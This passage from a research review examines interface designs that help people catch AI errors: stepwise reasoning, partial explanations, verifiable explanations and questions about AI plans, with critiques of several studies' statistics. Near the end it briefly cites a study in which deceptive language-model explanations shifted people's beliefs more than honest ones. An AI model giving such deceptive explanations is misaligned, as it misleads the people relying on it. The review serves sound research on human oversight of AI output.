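The size of the gain also depends on how hard the plain text was to check. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study found 66% of the faulty steps with plain text, whereas participants in Lim and colleagues' study found 95.5% with plain step-by-step text. The two studies used different problems and errors, but a team whose display is already easy to check should expect less improvement than Zhou and colleagues found.

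Students were most satisfied with the graph, but stepped text scored highest on whether they would want to study maths with it in future. Plain text came last on both questions. No student compared two formats, so these ratings don't show a direct preference. Students gave stepped text low ratings, similar to those for plain text, for helping them understand the solution and find errors, even though it had apparently helped them find more errors. Of the students who used stepped text, 82% were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time.

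### Steps that users can correct

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to let users check each step without remembering the rest. The model writes out each step's goal, assumptions and conclusion. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. Users who find a mistake can write a correction at that step, and the model keeps the steps before it and reworks the rest.

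In the lamp example, such a step might list the goal as finding a price that leaves 20% profit and the assumption as a cost of €80. The shopkeeper could then add that the 20% refers to the selling price, and the model would recalculate. But she would have to notice that this detail was missing, and separating the goal from the assumption doesn't guarantee she will.

Schröppel tested the design with 80 people on Prolific, who checked four solutions that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, had written for school maths problems. Two solutions were right and two contained mistakes the model had made itself, whereas Zhou and colleagues planted the errors in their study. One group saw the self-contained steps and the other saw ordinary step-by-step text. The best quarter of participants earned a bonus.

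| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People rated the self-contained steps as significantly easier to use and more useful, but Schröppel tested these ratings only for a difference in the design's favour. With a two-sided test, like the one used for accuracy, probably only the difference in ease of use would be significant. Accuracy and success in correcting the model were both lower with the new design, though not significantly.

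The last row of the table leaves out people who accepted both wrong solutions: 24 of 37 with self-contained steps and 19 of 43 with ordinary text. Combining these counts with the accuracy figures puts overreliance between 65% and 76% with self-contained steps, and between 44% and 64% with ordinary text. The difference in how many people accepted both wrong solutions could still be chance (p is about .06). The two groups also saw solutions written from different prompts, so the mistakes may have been harder to spot in one of them. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that this design reduces overreliance.

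Length may be part of the problem. Because every step repeats the context it needs, the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary text, though some of this was formatting code that users don't see. Schröppel suggests the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. Zhou and colleagues' formats may have helped people find errors because they rearranged much the same content without making it so much longer. Their students may also have searched harder because almost every solution contained errors.

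Schröppel's final sample excludes about a third of the 122 recruits. Some had failed attention checks, and 36 had copied text from the problem or solution at least twice. The study discouraged copying to keep participants from using outside tools. The results therefore describe people who checked the solutions themselves, whereas some users of a real product would presumably paste the problem into another AI.

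### Optional opening and required stepping

None of these experiments compared optional reasoning with reasoning that users have to go through. In the meal experiment and in Fernandes and colleagues' study, users had to click a button to see the answer. In a chat product, users get the answer even if they never open the collapsed reasoning, so the people least inclined to check it can skip it.

How much this matters depends on how often users open the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Let q be that share, and let w₁ and w₀ be the shares of wrong answers they accept with the reasoning open and closed. Then:

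overreliance = q·w₁ + (1 − q)·w₀

Suppose, with invented figures, that reading the reasoning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. If users open the reasoning for one wrong answer in ten, overall acceptance falls only to 58%. If they open it for half of them, it falls to 50%. If reading makes no difference, as in Palod and colleagues' study of full traces, opening the reasoning more often won't lower acceptance.

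A collapsed display of the reasoning can work even if users rarely open it. A user might open the reasoning behind half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, this user opens it for only 12% of answers. The user mostly doesn't look, as bcherny wrote of Claude Code's users, but still checks half of the wrong answers. To judge the display, a company would need separate opening rates for right and wrong answers.

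Users can judge when to open the reasoning only if wrong answers tend to look suspicious. A price of €96 for a lamp that cost €80 looks reasonable, so a shopkeeper would have no reason to check it. Comparing people who open the reasoning with people who don't would not isolate the effect of reading it, because those who open it may already have doubts or be more careful. A company could instead show the reasoning by default to a random half of its users, leave it closed for the rest, and test both groups on problems with known answers.

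Required stepping would stop users from accepting the answer until they had opened every step, so even the least careful would have the reasoning in front of them. But they could still click "next" five times in a few seconds without reading it. Clicking through was not enough for the students in Zhou and colleagues' study, who also had to say which step was wrong. The results therefore show how well people can find errors when that is their task, and users who only had to click would probably find fewer.

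Requiring users to step through the reasoning also takes time on every answer, right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues' students spent about a minute on each solution and found roughly four in five faulty steps. At those rates, someone checking 100 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time would spend 100 minutes and catch four of the five errors. The selective user in the example above would spend 12 minutes and catch two. Catching the two extra errors would take 88 more minutes, and probably longer in practice, because people who rarely see an error are likely to read less closely than students who saw one in nearly every solution.

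## Showing only part of the reasoning

A partial explanation permanently omits some of the reasoning, whereas a step-by-step explanation eventually shows all of it. The designer hopes the user will work out the missing part and notice if it doesn't lead to the suggested answer.

### Two experiments with partial explanations

Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In their first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines of stated length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Participants received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

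Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The abstract doesn't include the acceptance rates behind this ranking, whether people rejected more correct suggestions, or how much effort the missing part required.

Leaving out part of an explanation could help some people and not others, as an invented example from the grammar task shows. Suppose the AI wants to change "its" to "it's" in "The dog wagged its tail". A full explanation might say that the tail belongs to the dog, so the sentence needs the possessive form, which is "it's". A partial one might stop at "possessive form". Someone who knows the rule will recall that the possessive is "its" and reject the suggestion, but someone who is unsure has read nothing false and may well accept it. The full explanation states the mistake, so even a person who only half remembers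 the rule has a chance of spotting it.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI.

De Jong and colleagues describe partial explanations as a way to activate cognitive forcing, but differences in evidence could produce the same ranking even if nobody thought harder. A partial explanation contains more evidence than no explanation and less than a full one, so people who see it should catch more errors than people who see none and fewer than people who see it all. To isolate the effect of forcing, researchers could show everyone the full explanation in the end but have one group complete a partial explanation first, so that both groups would have the same evidence.

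The abstract suggests using partial explanations where reducing overreliance is critical, as in medical diagnosis. In these two tasks, though, a team with that aim should have shown the full explanation. Leaving part of it out makes more sense when the full version has a drawback, such as being too long to check. The full traces that went with lower LSAT scores may have been too long in this way.

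### The effort of checking

The full explanations worked without any forcing, whereas people in the meal experiment followed most of the wrong suggestions that came with an ordinary explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations help only when they make checking easy, because people weigh up, perhaps unconsciously, whether to accept an answer, check it or do the task themselves. Accepting takes almost no effort, whereas they argue that in many earlier experiments studying the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. People may then skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants in their online study spent on explanations.

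Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in maze experiments. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI chose the correct one 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The first study assigned 340 people to see the AI's suggestion with or without the highlighted path. Half worked on easy and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares) and half on hard ones (50 × 50). Later studies replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, left, up" or changed the bonus for a right answer.

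The paper plots the rates of overreliance and gives numerical estimates from a statistical model. The table converts those estimates into odds, assuming they are log odds, as their size suggests.

| Comparison | Odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by a factor of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of none, easy mazes | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of none, medium mazes | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
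| Highlighted path instead of none, hard mazes | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard mazes | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Someone who would otherwise accept 60% of wrong answers in hard mazes would accept about 21% when shown the highlighted path. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the effect again in a later study of 114 people, and it was larger. Written directions, which people had to trace onto the maze themselves, did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty level compared with the AI's suggestion alone.

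The claim that explanations help more as tasks get harder is less certain. Without an explanation, people hardly ever accepted wrong answers in easy mazes (the odds were about 50 times lower than in medium ones), so the highlighted path had little overreliance to reduce. The interval for the effect in easy mazes is also wide enough to include the effect found in hard ones.

One small study in the series used a kind of partial explanation. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. They seemed to accept fewer wrong answers than people who saw the whole path, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. For another 15, the path changed from red to blue at the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Shortening the path did no harm, but this does not contradict the result from de Jong and colleagues, because the path stopped short only when the AI was wrong,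 so the gap served as a warning. Software that can tell where to stop the path can also detect that the answer is wrong, so it could tell the user directly.

In the last study, 76 people chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for fewer credits. On average, they were willing to give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People valued the kind of explanation that also reduced overreliance more, which supports the idea that they were weighing effort against reward.

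The maze studies did not replicate de Jong and colleagues' finding that people high in need for cognition gain more from explanations. Need for cognition made no clear difference in hard mazes. In medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that people low in need for cognition gained more.

### Explanations that prove something

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In one of its examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. This explanation is easy to read but useless for checking the label, because it leaves out the end of the review, which calls the film terrible. By contrast, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born.

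Fok and Weld compare good explanations to certificates in computer science. Finding a path through a large maze may take a long search, but confirming that a given path is legal takes only as long as following it. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. A rationale that the AI made up afterwards will do if the reader can check it.

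Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tests from earlier papers. In the five tests where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so hindsight may have influenced their decisions, especially as they regard verifiability as a matter of degree.

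If verifiability is a matter of degree, a partial explanation can still be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze might make checking easy enough to improve decisions. This idea fits the order in de Jong and colleagues' results and, again, doesn't depend on cognitive forcing.

A second thought experiment bears directly on the graph task. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is closest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help, because the reader still has to find the other two paths. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help. They did not test this, but the same logic applies to any explanation of a shortest route. Readers can confirm the suggested route's length by adding up its steps, but they still can't tell whether another route is shorter.

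Even with a perfect way to check an AI's answers, people still have to find the right answer when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell whether its answer is right. One of them solves 80% of problems alone and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, accepting only its correct answers, but the first gets 82% of the problems right and the second 55%.

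### A route and a legal argument

Suppose a driver can take one of three routes. An AI recommends the first and explains that its stretches of 4, 3 and 5 km add up to 12 km. The sum is correct, but the driver can't tell whether the route is the shortest. If the explanation also lists the stretches of the other two routes (6, 2 and 3 km, and 7 and 6 km), she can see within ten seconds that the second is only 11 km.

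Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and a language model replies with four pages that cite six court decisions. To check the citations, she would have to look up each decision, confirm that it supports the model's claim, and find out whether a later ruling overturned it. Even then, she wouldn't know whether the model had left out a decision that contradicts its answer.

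The account from Vasconcelos and colleagues, which they state in words, suggests a rough rule for when people will check. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and c the cost of checking. Let G be what the user gains by replacing a wrong answer with a right one, minus the work of finding it. If a check always reveals a mistake, it is worth making when

c < (1 − p)·G

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing designs work by making it harder to rely on the AI. If forcing adds effort f to accepting an answer unchecked, the condition becomes c < (1 − p)·G + f. The table uses invented figures, measured in time. The user thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, and G is four minutes for the route and an hour for the legal question.

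| | Time worth spending on a check | Time a check takes | Extra cost needed before people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route, all three routes listed | 12 seconds | 10 seconds | None |
| Route, only the suggested one listed | 12 seconds | 25 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Legal argument | 3 minutes | 40 minutes | 37 minutes |

Forcing should therefore add little when all three routes are listed, because people will check anyway. It should add most when checking takes slightly longer than people think it is worth, as in the second row. For the legal argument, a short pause or a required click should not help, though it might make the tenant more suspicious of everything.

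The extra burden also has to fall on people who don't check. A 30-second delay slows everyone equally, so it encourages checking only if people can use the time to check.

Fok and Weld expect forcing to work better with explanations that are easy to verify, while the maze studies suggest that such explanations can make forcing unnecessary. Both can be true because people need less forcing as checking gets easier, until they need none. But they need more if they trust the AI more. If the driver thinks the AI is right 99% of the time, checking the route is worth only 2.4 seconds to her, so she would need some forcing to make even the ten-second comparison. Skipping the comparison may be sensible, even though researchers would count any wrong answer she accepted as overreliance.

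### Visual puzzles and LSAT questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested part of this prediction by comparing explanations across two kinds of task. One hundred science and engineering students solved RAVEN puzzles, which involve finding the pattern in a grid of shapes and choosing the missing shape. Another 80 students answered LSAT questions. Each group of 20 students received a different kind of help with ten problems, six of which the AI got right. The students earned money for each correct answer.

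| | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, answer with language-model explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% (calculated) |
| RAVEN, answer with probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| LSAT, answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| LSAT, answer with language-model explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| LSAT, answer with expert explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

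Correcting a wrong answer meant both rejecting it and finding the right one, so the second column is not simply the opposite of overreliance. In the RAVEN puzzles, students without AI got 25% right, while the four groups with AI scored between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences among them. Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points, to above the AI's own 60%.

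The contrast between the route and the legal argument might suggest the opposite. A puzzle made of shapes looks easy to check by eye, while LSAT questions depend on arguments in prose. Fok and Weld list explanations of LSAT-style problems from an earlier study among those that don't allow verification.

Differences between the explanations may account for the reversal. For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, so students who saw all of them could compare the options directly. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three or four lines justifying only the answer it selected. They also point out that students had to translate the puzzle explanations back into shapes.

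On this reading, the results fit the cost-benefit account, but only because the reading came after the results. If researchers judge an explanation easy to check because it worked, no result could count against the account. A fair test would first measure how long a separate group takes to check each explanation, then use those times to predict where explanations and forcing would help. The two tasks also used different models, and within the RAVEN study the groups solved different sets of puzzles.

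The gain in overall LSAT accuracy is large enough to take seriously even with 20 students per group. The gain in correcting wrong answers is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both measures, which is probably a copying error, and the differences in correction rates look too small to have produced that statistic.

None of these groups used a forcing design, but in a separate study, 27 students had to answer RAVEN puzzles before seeing any help. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation, which was either the language model's text or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but not their accuracy. Answering first evidently didn't make these explanations useful, as the account would predict if they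 were hard to check. However, the study had no comparison group that skipped the first answer.

When students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own first answer, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. De Jong similarly observed that people engage with cognitive forcing when they feel able to reason alone. If confidence determines who resists the AI, a partial explanation will be least useful to people who doubt they can work out the missing reasoning.

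## Answering questions about the reasoning before accepting the result

A question gives users something specific to think about, whereas a partial explanation leaves them to notice what is missing. This could help people who don't know where to start checking, provided the question is about the right step. In one of the two main experiments on this design, the questions came from an AI that was always right. In the other, people answered questions about an AI's plans, some of which contained errors.

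### Turning an explanation into a question

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements were logically valid, that is, whether the stated reason supported the claim. The researchers compared an AI's explanations with questions that conveyed the same information, and with no help at all. An invented statement shows the difference:

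| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| No help | "My neighbour broke her wrist on an electric scooter, so scooters are more dangerous than bicycles." |
| Explanation | The same statement, then: "This is invalid, because one accident doesn't show which vehicle causes more injuries." |
| Question | The same statement, then: "If one person breaks her wrist on a scooter, does it follow that scooters are more dangerous than bicycles?" |

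MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports a study of 210 people, who judged flawed statements significantly more accurately when given questions than when given explanations or no help. The questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

Because the AI was always right, anyone who adopted its verdicts would have made no mistakes. The people who saw explanations and still misjudged flawed statements had therefore ignored or misunderstood correct advice, which is underreliance. The experiment shows that a question can convey a correct criticism better than an explanation can. It doesn't show whether questions stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers, because the AI never gave any.

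The advantage may arise because people resist being told that an argument they like is bad, but find it harder to dismiss a flaw they have noticed themselves. Alternatively, the questions may only have made people warier, since people may take "Does it follow?" as a hint that it doesn't. Danry and colleagues claim the gain only for flawed statements, so both explanations remain possible.

In *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä presented the study as a possible remedy for the falsehoods and inconsistent logic of chatbots such as ChatGPT. For that to work, the chatbot would have to ask about its own mistakes. The AI in the experiment always had correct information about which statements were flawed, but a model that has made a mistake usually hasn't detected it. The result applies more directly to a reliable second program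 that questions the chatbot's reasoning.

### Reviewing an AI's plan

Many AI tools now propose a plan of steps before they produce a document or a program. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans in an online experiment with 214 people and interviews with 12 others, all recruited through Prolific. GPT-4o wrote the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone reviewed the same material.

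The researchers told GPT-4o to put one error into the plan for three of the five tasks. The draft then followed the faulty plan.

| Task | Length of source text | Error in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | 22 words | None |
| Report on reviews of an app | 971 words | One step emphasises praise, although many reviews are negative |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | 944 words | None |
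| Summary of council minutes for a mayor | 592 words | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asks for |
| News summary for the Anne Frank House | 465 words | Two unnecessary steps dilute the new findings |

Each task went as follows:

1. Participants read the task and the source text, clicked a button, and saw the plan followed by the draft.
2. They rated how well they understood the plan and how close the plan and draft were to being ready.
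3. They answered the questions for their condition, or clicked "Proceed" if they had none.
4. They rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI.
5. They rated the mental effort involved.

The questions therefore came after people had seen the draft and recorded a first opinion of it. One caption in the paper places them before the draft, but the detailed procedure and the questionnaires place them after it. By then, a polished draft may already have convinced readers that the plan was sound. Asking the questions about the plan alone might have had a larger effect, and would have saved the time spent reading a draft built on a bad plan.

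In the assumptions condition, people had to open at least one step of the plan and identify the assumptions behind it. They could tick suggested answers or write their own. For the step that emphasised praise in the app reviews, the two suggestions were that highlighting positives keeps the team confident, and that this matters most, or that a balanced view is more persuasive.

In the what-if condition, people first chose the most critical step of the plan, then wrote a few words on what would happen if that step failed or changed. The wording of the question was the same for every task. A third group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question, and a fourth answered neither. The researchers treated neither question as having a right answer, so people could continue without finding the error.

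### Overreliance, underreliance and effort

Ghosh and colleagues measured reliance from the written feedback. They counted a response as overreliance if the plan contained an error that the feedback didn't identify, and as underreliance if the plan had no planted error but the person rejected the plan or draft. The paper shows the rates in charts without giving the numbers, so the table only ranks them.

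| | No question | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Overreliance | Between | Lowest | Highest | Between |
| Underreliance | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Changed their readiness rating | Least often | Most often | Second least often | Second most often |
| Mental demand of the questions | – | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Rated helpfulness of the questions | – | Lowest | Between | Highest |

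The only significant difference in overreliance was between the assumptions and what-if groups (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its size can be estimated from Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two variables are related, which was 0.19. For two groups of similar size with an average rate p,

difference in rates ≈ 2V√(p(1 − p))

The difference works out to 19 percentage points if the average rate of overreliance was 50%, and 15 points if it was 20% or 80%. The test treated all responses as independent, although each person reviewed three faulty plans. If the correlation between one person's responses was 0.2, the difference would still be significant, but only narrowly.

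A designer deciding whether to add a question needs to know how asking one compares with asking none, and that difference was not significant. It must have been smaller than about 14 points to go undetected. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore rests on comparing it with another question, which did numerically worse than asking nothing.

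None of the differences in underreliance was significant. Still, the assumptions group had the lowest rates of both underreliance and overreliance, so there is no sign that the question merely made people warier. The measure of underreliance is weak, though, because it comes from only two tasks, one of which was a 45-word library notice that gave people little to object to.

People in the assumptions group changed their readiness rating significantly more often than those who had no question or the what-if question, but no significant difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The measure also counts someone who becomes more satisfied with a faulty draft the same as someone who becomes less satisfied, so a changed rating is not necessarily an improvement. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking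 changed their ratings less often, perhaps because they had read more carefully the first time.

Overall cognitive load did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .39). When people rated only the questions, they found the assumptions question significantly less demanding than the two questions together, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if question alone. The paper doesn't report times by condition, so it is unknown how much time the questions added.

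### A contradiction in the statistics

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict whether each person judged a plan correctly, adjusting for the task and for personal traits. In the raw averages, the assumptions group judged the plans most accurately, followed by the group with both questions, the group with no question and the what-if group. The model reversed this order, with adjusted accuracy of 33% for assumptions, 42% for both, 52% for no question and 58% for what-if.

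The most likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. The task results support this, because people were less accurate on average when the plan contained an error, yet the model gives these tasks a higher probability of an accurate judgement. Parts of the paper's commentary also describe the low figure for the assumptions group as a good result.

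If the figures are error rates, adjusted accuracy was 67% with the assumptions question and 48% with no question. The odds of a mistake would be 55% lower with the question (p = .002), which would be much stronger evidence for the question than the simple comparison provides. But the paper also gives p = .33 for what seems to be the same comparison, after a correction for testing several pairs. Such a correction would not normally raise .002 that far. Until the researchers resolve this, readers can't tell from the model whether the assumptions question is better than no question.

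The group sizes are another reason for doubt. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in rotation, so the groups should have started out almost equal. Since 60 people finished in the group without questions, at least 60 or so must have started in each group, and about a quarter or more of the assumptions group must have left before the end. Ghosh and colleagues describe the differences in group size as minor, but if the people who left were the least patient, those who remained would have caught more errors even without the question. Impatience with the questions can't fully explain why people left, because nearly as many people finished in the group with both questions as in the group with none.

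### Why the assumptions question may have worked better

Ghosh and colleagues designed the two questions to exercise different skills from a framework by the psychologist Diane Halpern. Naming an assumption is meant to exercise argument analysis, which involves finding and judging the premises behind a conclusion. Imagining a changed step is meant to exercise hypothesis testing. They argue that argument analysis suits plans better because each step already contains assumptions that a reader can examine one at a time. Hypothesis testing takes more effort because the reader must imagine a different plan and trace its consequences.

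People's comments about their own thinking don't fit this explanation well. When the researchers sorted the comments by skill, the assumptions group most often showed signs of hypothesis testing, and the what-if group most often showed signs of argument analysis. The difference between the groups was not significant, but the comments give no sign that each question produced the intended kind of thinking.

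A simpler explanation is that the assumptions question often gave people a hint. In the app task, anyone who opened the step about emphasising praise saw a suggested answer that mentioned a balanced view, which the draft lacked. In the council task, one suggested answer for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", and the plan had left out action items. The suggested answers for the faulty steps in the Anne Frank task also raised the question of whether the summary needed to cover every theme, or her emotional legacy.

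People saw these hints only if they opened the steps containing them. In the app task, opening one of the six steps at random would reveal the hint 17% of the time, and opening three would reveal it half the time. On average, people opened more than the one required step, and they may have picked steps that already looked odd. Comparing people who opened a faulty step with those who opened only sound ones would give a rough idea of how much the hints mattered, although more careful people probably opened more steps.

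The what-if question didn't help in this way, and it could even have drawn attention away from the error. A step is critical if the rest of the plan depends on it, but that doesn't make it likely to be wrong. In the app task, a participant could reasonably choose the first step, reading and sorting the reviews, and write that the report would be useless without it. That answer is true but doesn't address the emphasis on praise. In the council task, nobody could choose the missing step because it wasn't on the list.

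Asking what would happen if a step failed treats the step as sound. One interviewee said the question helped them see the importance of each step. Explaining why a step matters may make people more convinced that the plan is good. This could be why the what-if group had the highest rate of overreliance, although its rate was not significantly higher than in the group without questions.

The two conditions also differed in format. Ticking a suggested answer takes less effort than writing one, and the assumptions question let people examine several steps, while the what-if question covered only one. Any of these differences could have produced the result, so the result doesn't show that argument analysis is the better skill to target.

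If the hints caused most of the effect, the result for the group with both questions is easier to understand. That group could see the same hints as the assumptions group, and the what-if question that followed added none. The what-if question may also have drawn attention away from a weak step and back to an important one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest instead that a second question divides attention too much and adds effort without adding insight. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it could easily have missed a ten-point difference in overreliance between one question and two. The result gives designers no reason to add the second question, but it doesn't establish that adding it is harmful.

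### Questions that feel helpful

In the online experiment, people rated how helpful the questions had been after each task. Those who answered both the what-if question and the assumptions question rated them as more helpful than those who answered only one. According to the abstract, users also perceived the what-if question as more helpful than the assumptions question, but the evidence for this is thin because the ratings did not differ significantly when each question was used alone.

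The interviews suggest the opposite. The 12 interviewees worked through the app report and the medicines essay under three conditions: an assumptions question, a what-if question and no question. Six liked the assumptions question best, four the what-if question and one no question. Seven said the assumptions question helped their critical thinking most, and five named the what-if question. For everyday use, five would keep the assumptions question, three the what-if question, two both and two neither.

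The mismatch between ratings and results therefore mainly concerns the pair of questions, which people rated as most helpful even though it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. The 2021 meal experiment reported a different mismatch, in which people disliked the designs that worked best.

The wording of the survey may explain much of this. Participants rated how helpful the questions had been "in providing feedback", and they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. Writing two sentences about what would happen if a step failed gave them material for the feedback box, whether or not those sentences addressed the real error. The questions may therefore have helped participants express their opinions without helping them form better ones. One interviewee said the what-if question put into words what they were already thinking.

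People may also have underrated the assumptions question because most steps were sound. Someone who opened four steps would typically find three or four unremarkable assumptions, and might remember the exercise as tedious even if one step had led them to the error. Two interviewees found the question annoying or saw no added benefit in it.

### How far the results carry over

Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so a question's apparent success may depend on three particular plans. In the council task, for example, participants were supposed to notice that the summary left out follow-up actions, but the minutes contain hardly any. The draft also says that a councilmember named Richardson introduced the motion and that it passed unanimously, but the minutes establish neither claim. A participant who spotted this mistake but missed the planted one would apparently count as overreliant,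 because the researchers compared the feedback with their own list of errors.

The method may also have favoured the assumptions question. People who had just read about a balanced view could repeat the phrase in their feedback and receive credit for finding the error, even if they would have approved the draft in real life. Participants did not have to decide whether to send the report. The paper reports how well two coders agreed on the comments about critical thinking, but not on the feedback used to measure overreliance.

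Participants earned £12.50 an hour and were reminded in the feedback box that the researchers would review the correctness and quality of what they wrote, so even the group without questions was looking for faults. In an office, people who saw no question might check much less, which would leave more room for a question to help. But people who did see a question might answer it as quickly as possible to get rid of it, as participants could here by ticking one box or writing "No impact". We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

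Another problem arises when the same model writes both the reasoning and the questions. GPT-4o wrote both in this experiment, but the researchers had requested the errors in the plans, and the suggested answers happened to point to them. A model that makes an unintended mistake is likely to miss it again when writing the question. In the lamp example, a model that has taken 20% of the cost might write a question about whether the €80 cost includes delivery. The shopkeeper would check the invoice, find that it does, and trust the €96 more.

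One of the suggested answers in the experiment shows how a question can mislead. For the last step of the app task, it mentions a 300-word limit that isn't in the instructions. A participant who believed it could have criticised the 521-word draft for its length instead of its bias. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. They tested explanations, so it is still unclear whether misleading questions are equally persuasive.

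### Hints and generic questions

The results of the two experiments are consistent if a question's effect depends mainly on how much it reveals. Danry and colleagues' questions contained the information that supported a correct verdict. Many of the assumptions questions mentioned the planted error, though people saw this only if they opened the right step. The what-if question revealed nothing, since it could have accompanied any plan.

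A question can exercise either of the two skills with or without a hint, as the lamp example shows:

| | Generic question | Question aimed at the weak step |
|---|---|---|
| About an assumption | What does this step take for granted? | Does this step assume that the 20% is a share of the cost? |
| About a change | What would happen if this step changed? | What would the price be if the 20% were a share of the selling price? |

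Either of the aimed questions would probably lead the shopkeeper to €100. Either of the generic ones would leave her to think of the selling price herself, which she had already failed to do. Ghosh and colleagues compared questions about assumptions, often aimed at the error, with a generic question about a change. An experiment with all four versions could separate the effect of the skill from that of the hint. It should also include sound reasoning with equally pointed questions, to test whether people start rejecting correct answers.

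An aimed question is useful only if it usually hits the weak step. Suppose, with invented figures, that people accept 60% of wrong answers when there is no question, 25% when a question points to the mistake, and 70% when it points to a sound step and so reassures them. If h is the share of wrong answers for which the question finds the mistake, then:

overreliance = 0.25h + 0.70(1 − h)

Overreliance falls to 34% when h is 80% and rises to about 66% when h is 10%. The questions do more harm than good when h is below about 22%. If a model questions its own reasoning, h could well be below that level for its most confident mistakes. A different model, or a program that recalculates the result by another method, is more likely to find them.

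A program that can locate the weak step could either tell the user about it or ask a question about it. Danry and colleagues' result is a reason to ask, since their participants caught more flawed statements when an AI that was never wrong asked questions than when it gave explanations. But a user can check the objection in an explanation and reject it, while a question that points in the wrong direction is harder to recognise as a mistake because it contains no claim to check.

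## Explaining or justifying before use: AI-written code and writing suggestions

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for overreliance have been tested on decisions with a right and a wrong choice. People who ask an AI for code or help with a draft want something they can use, and they can often use it without understanding it. A forcing design can make them explain the code, or justify accepting a suggestion, before they go on.

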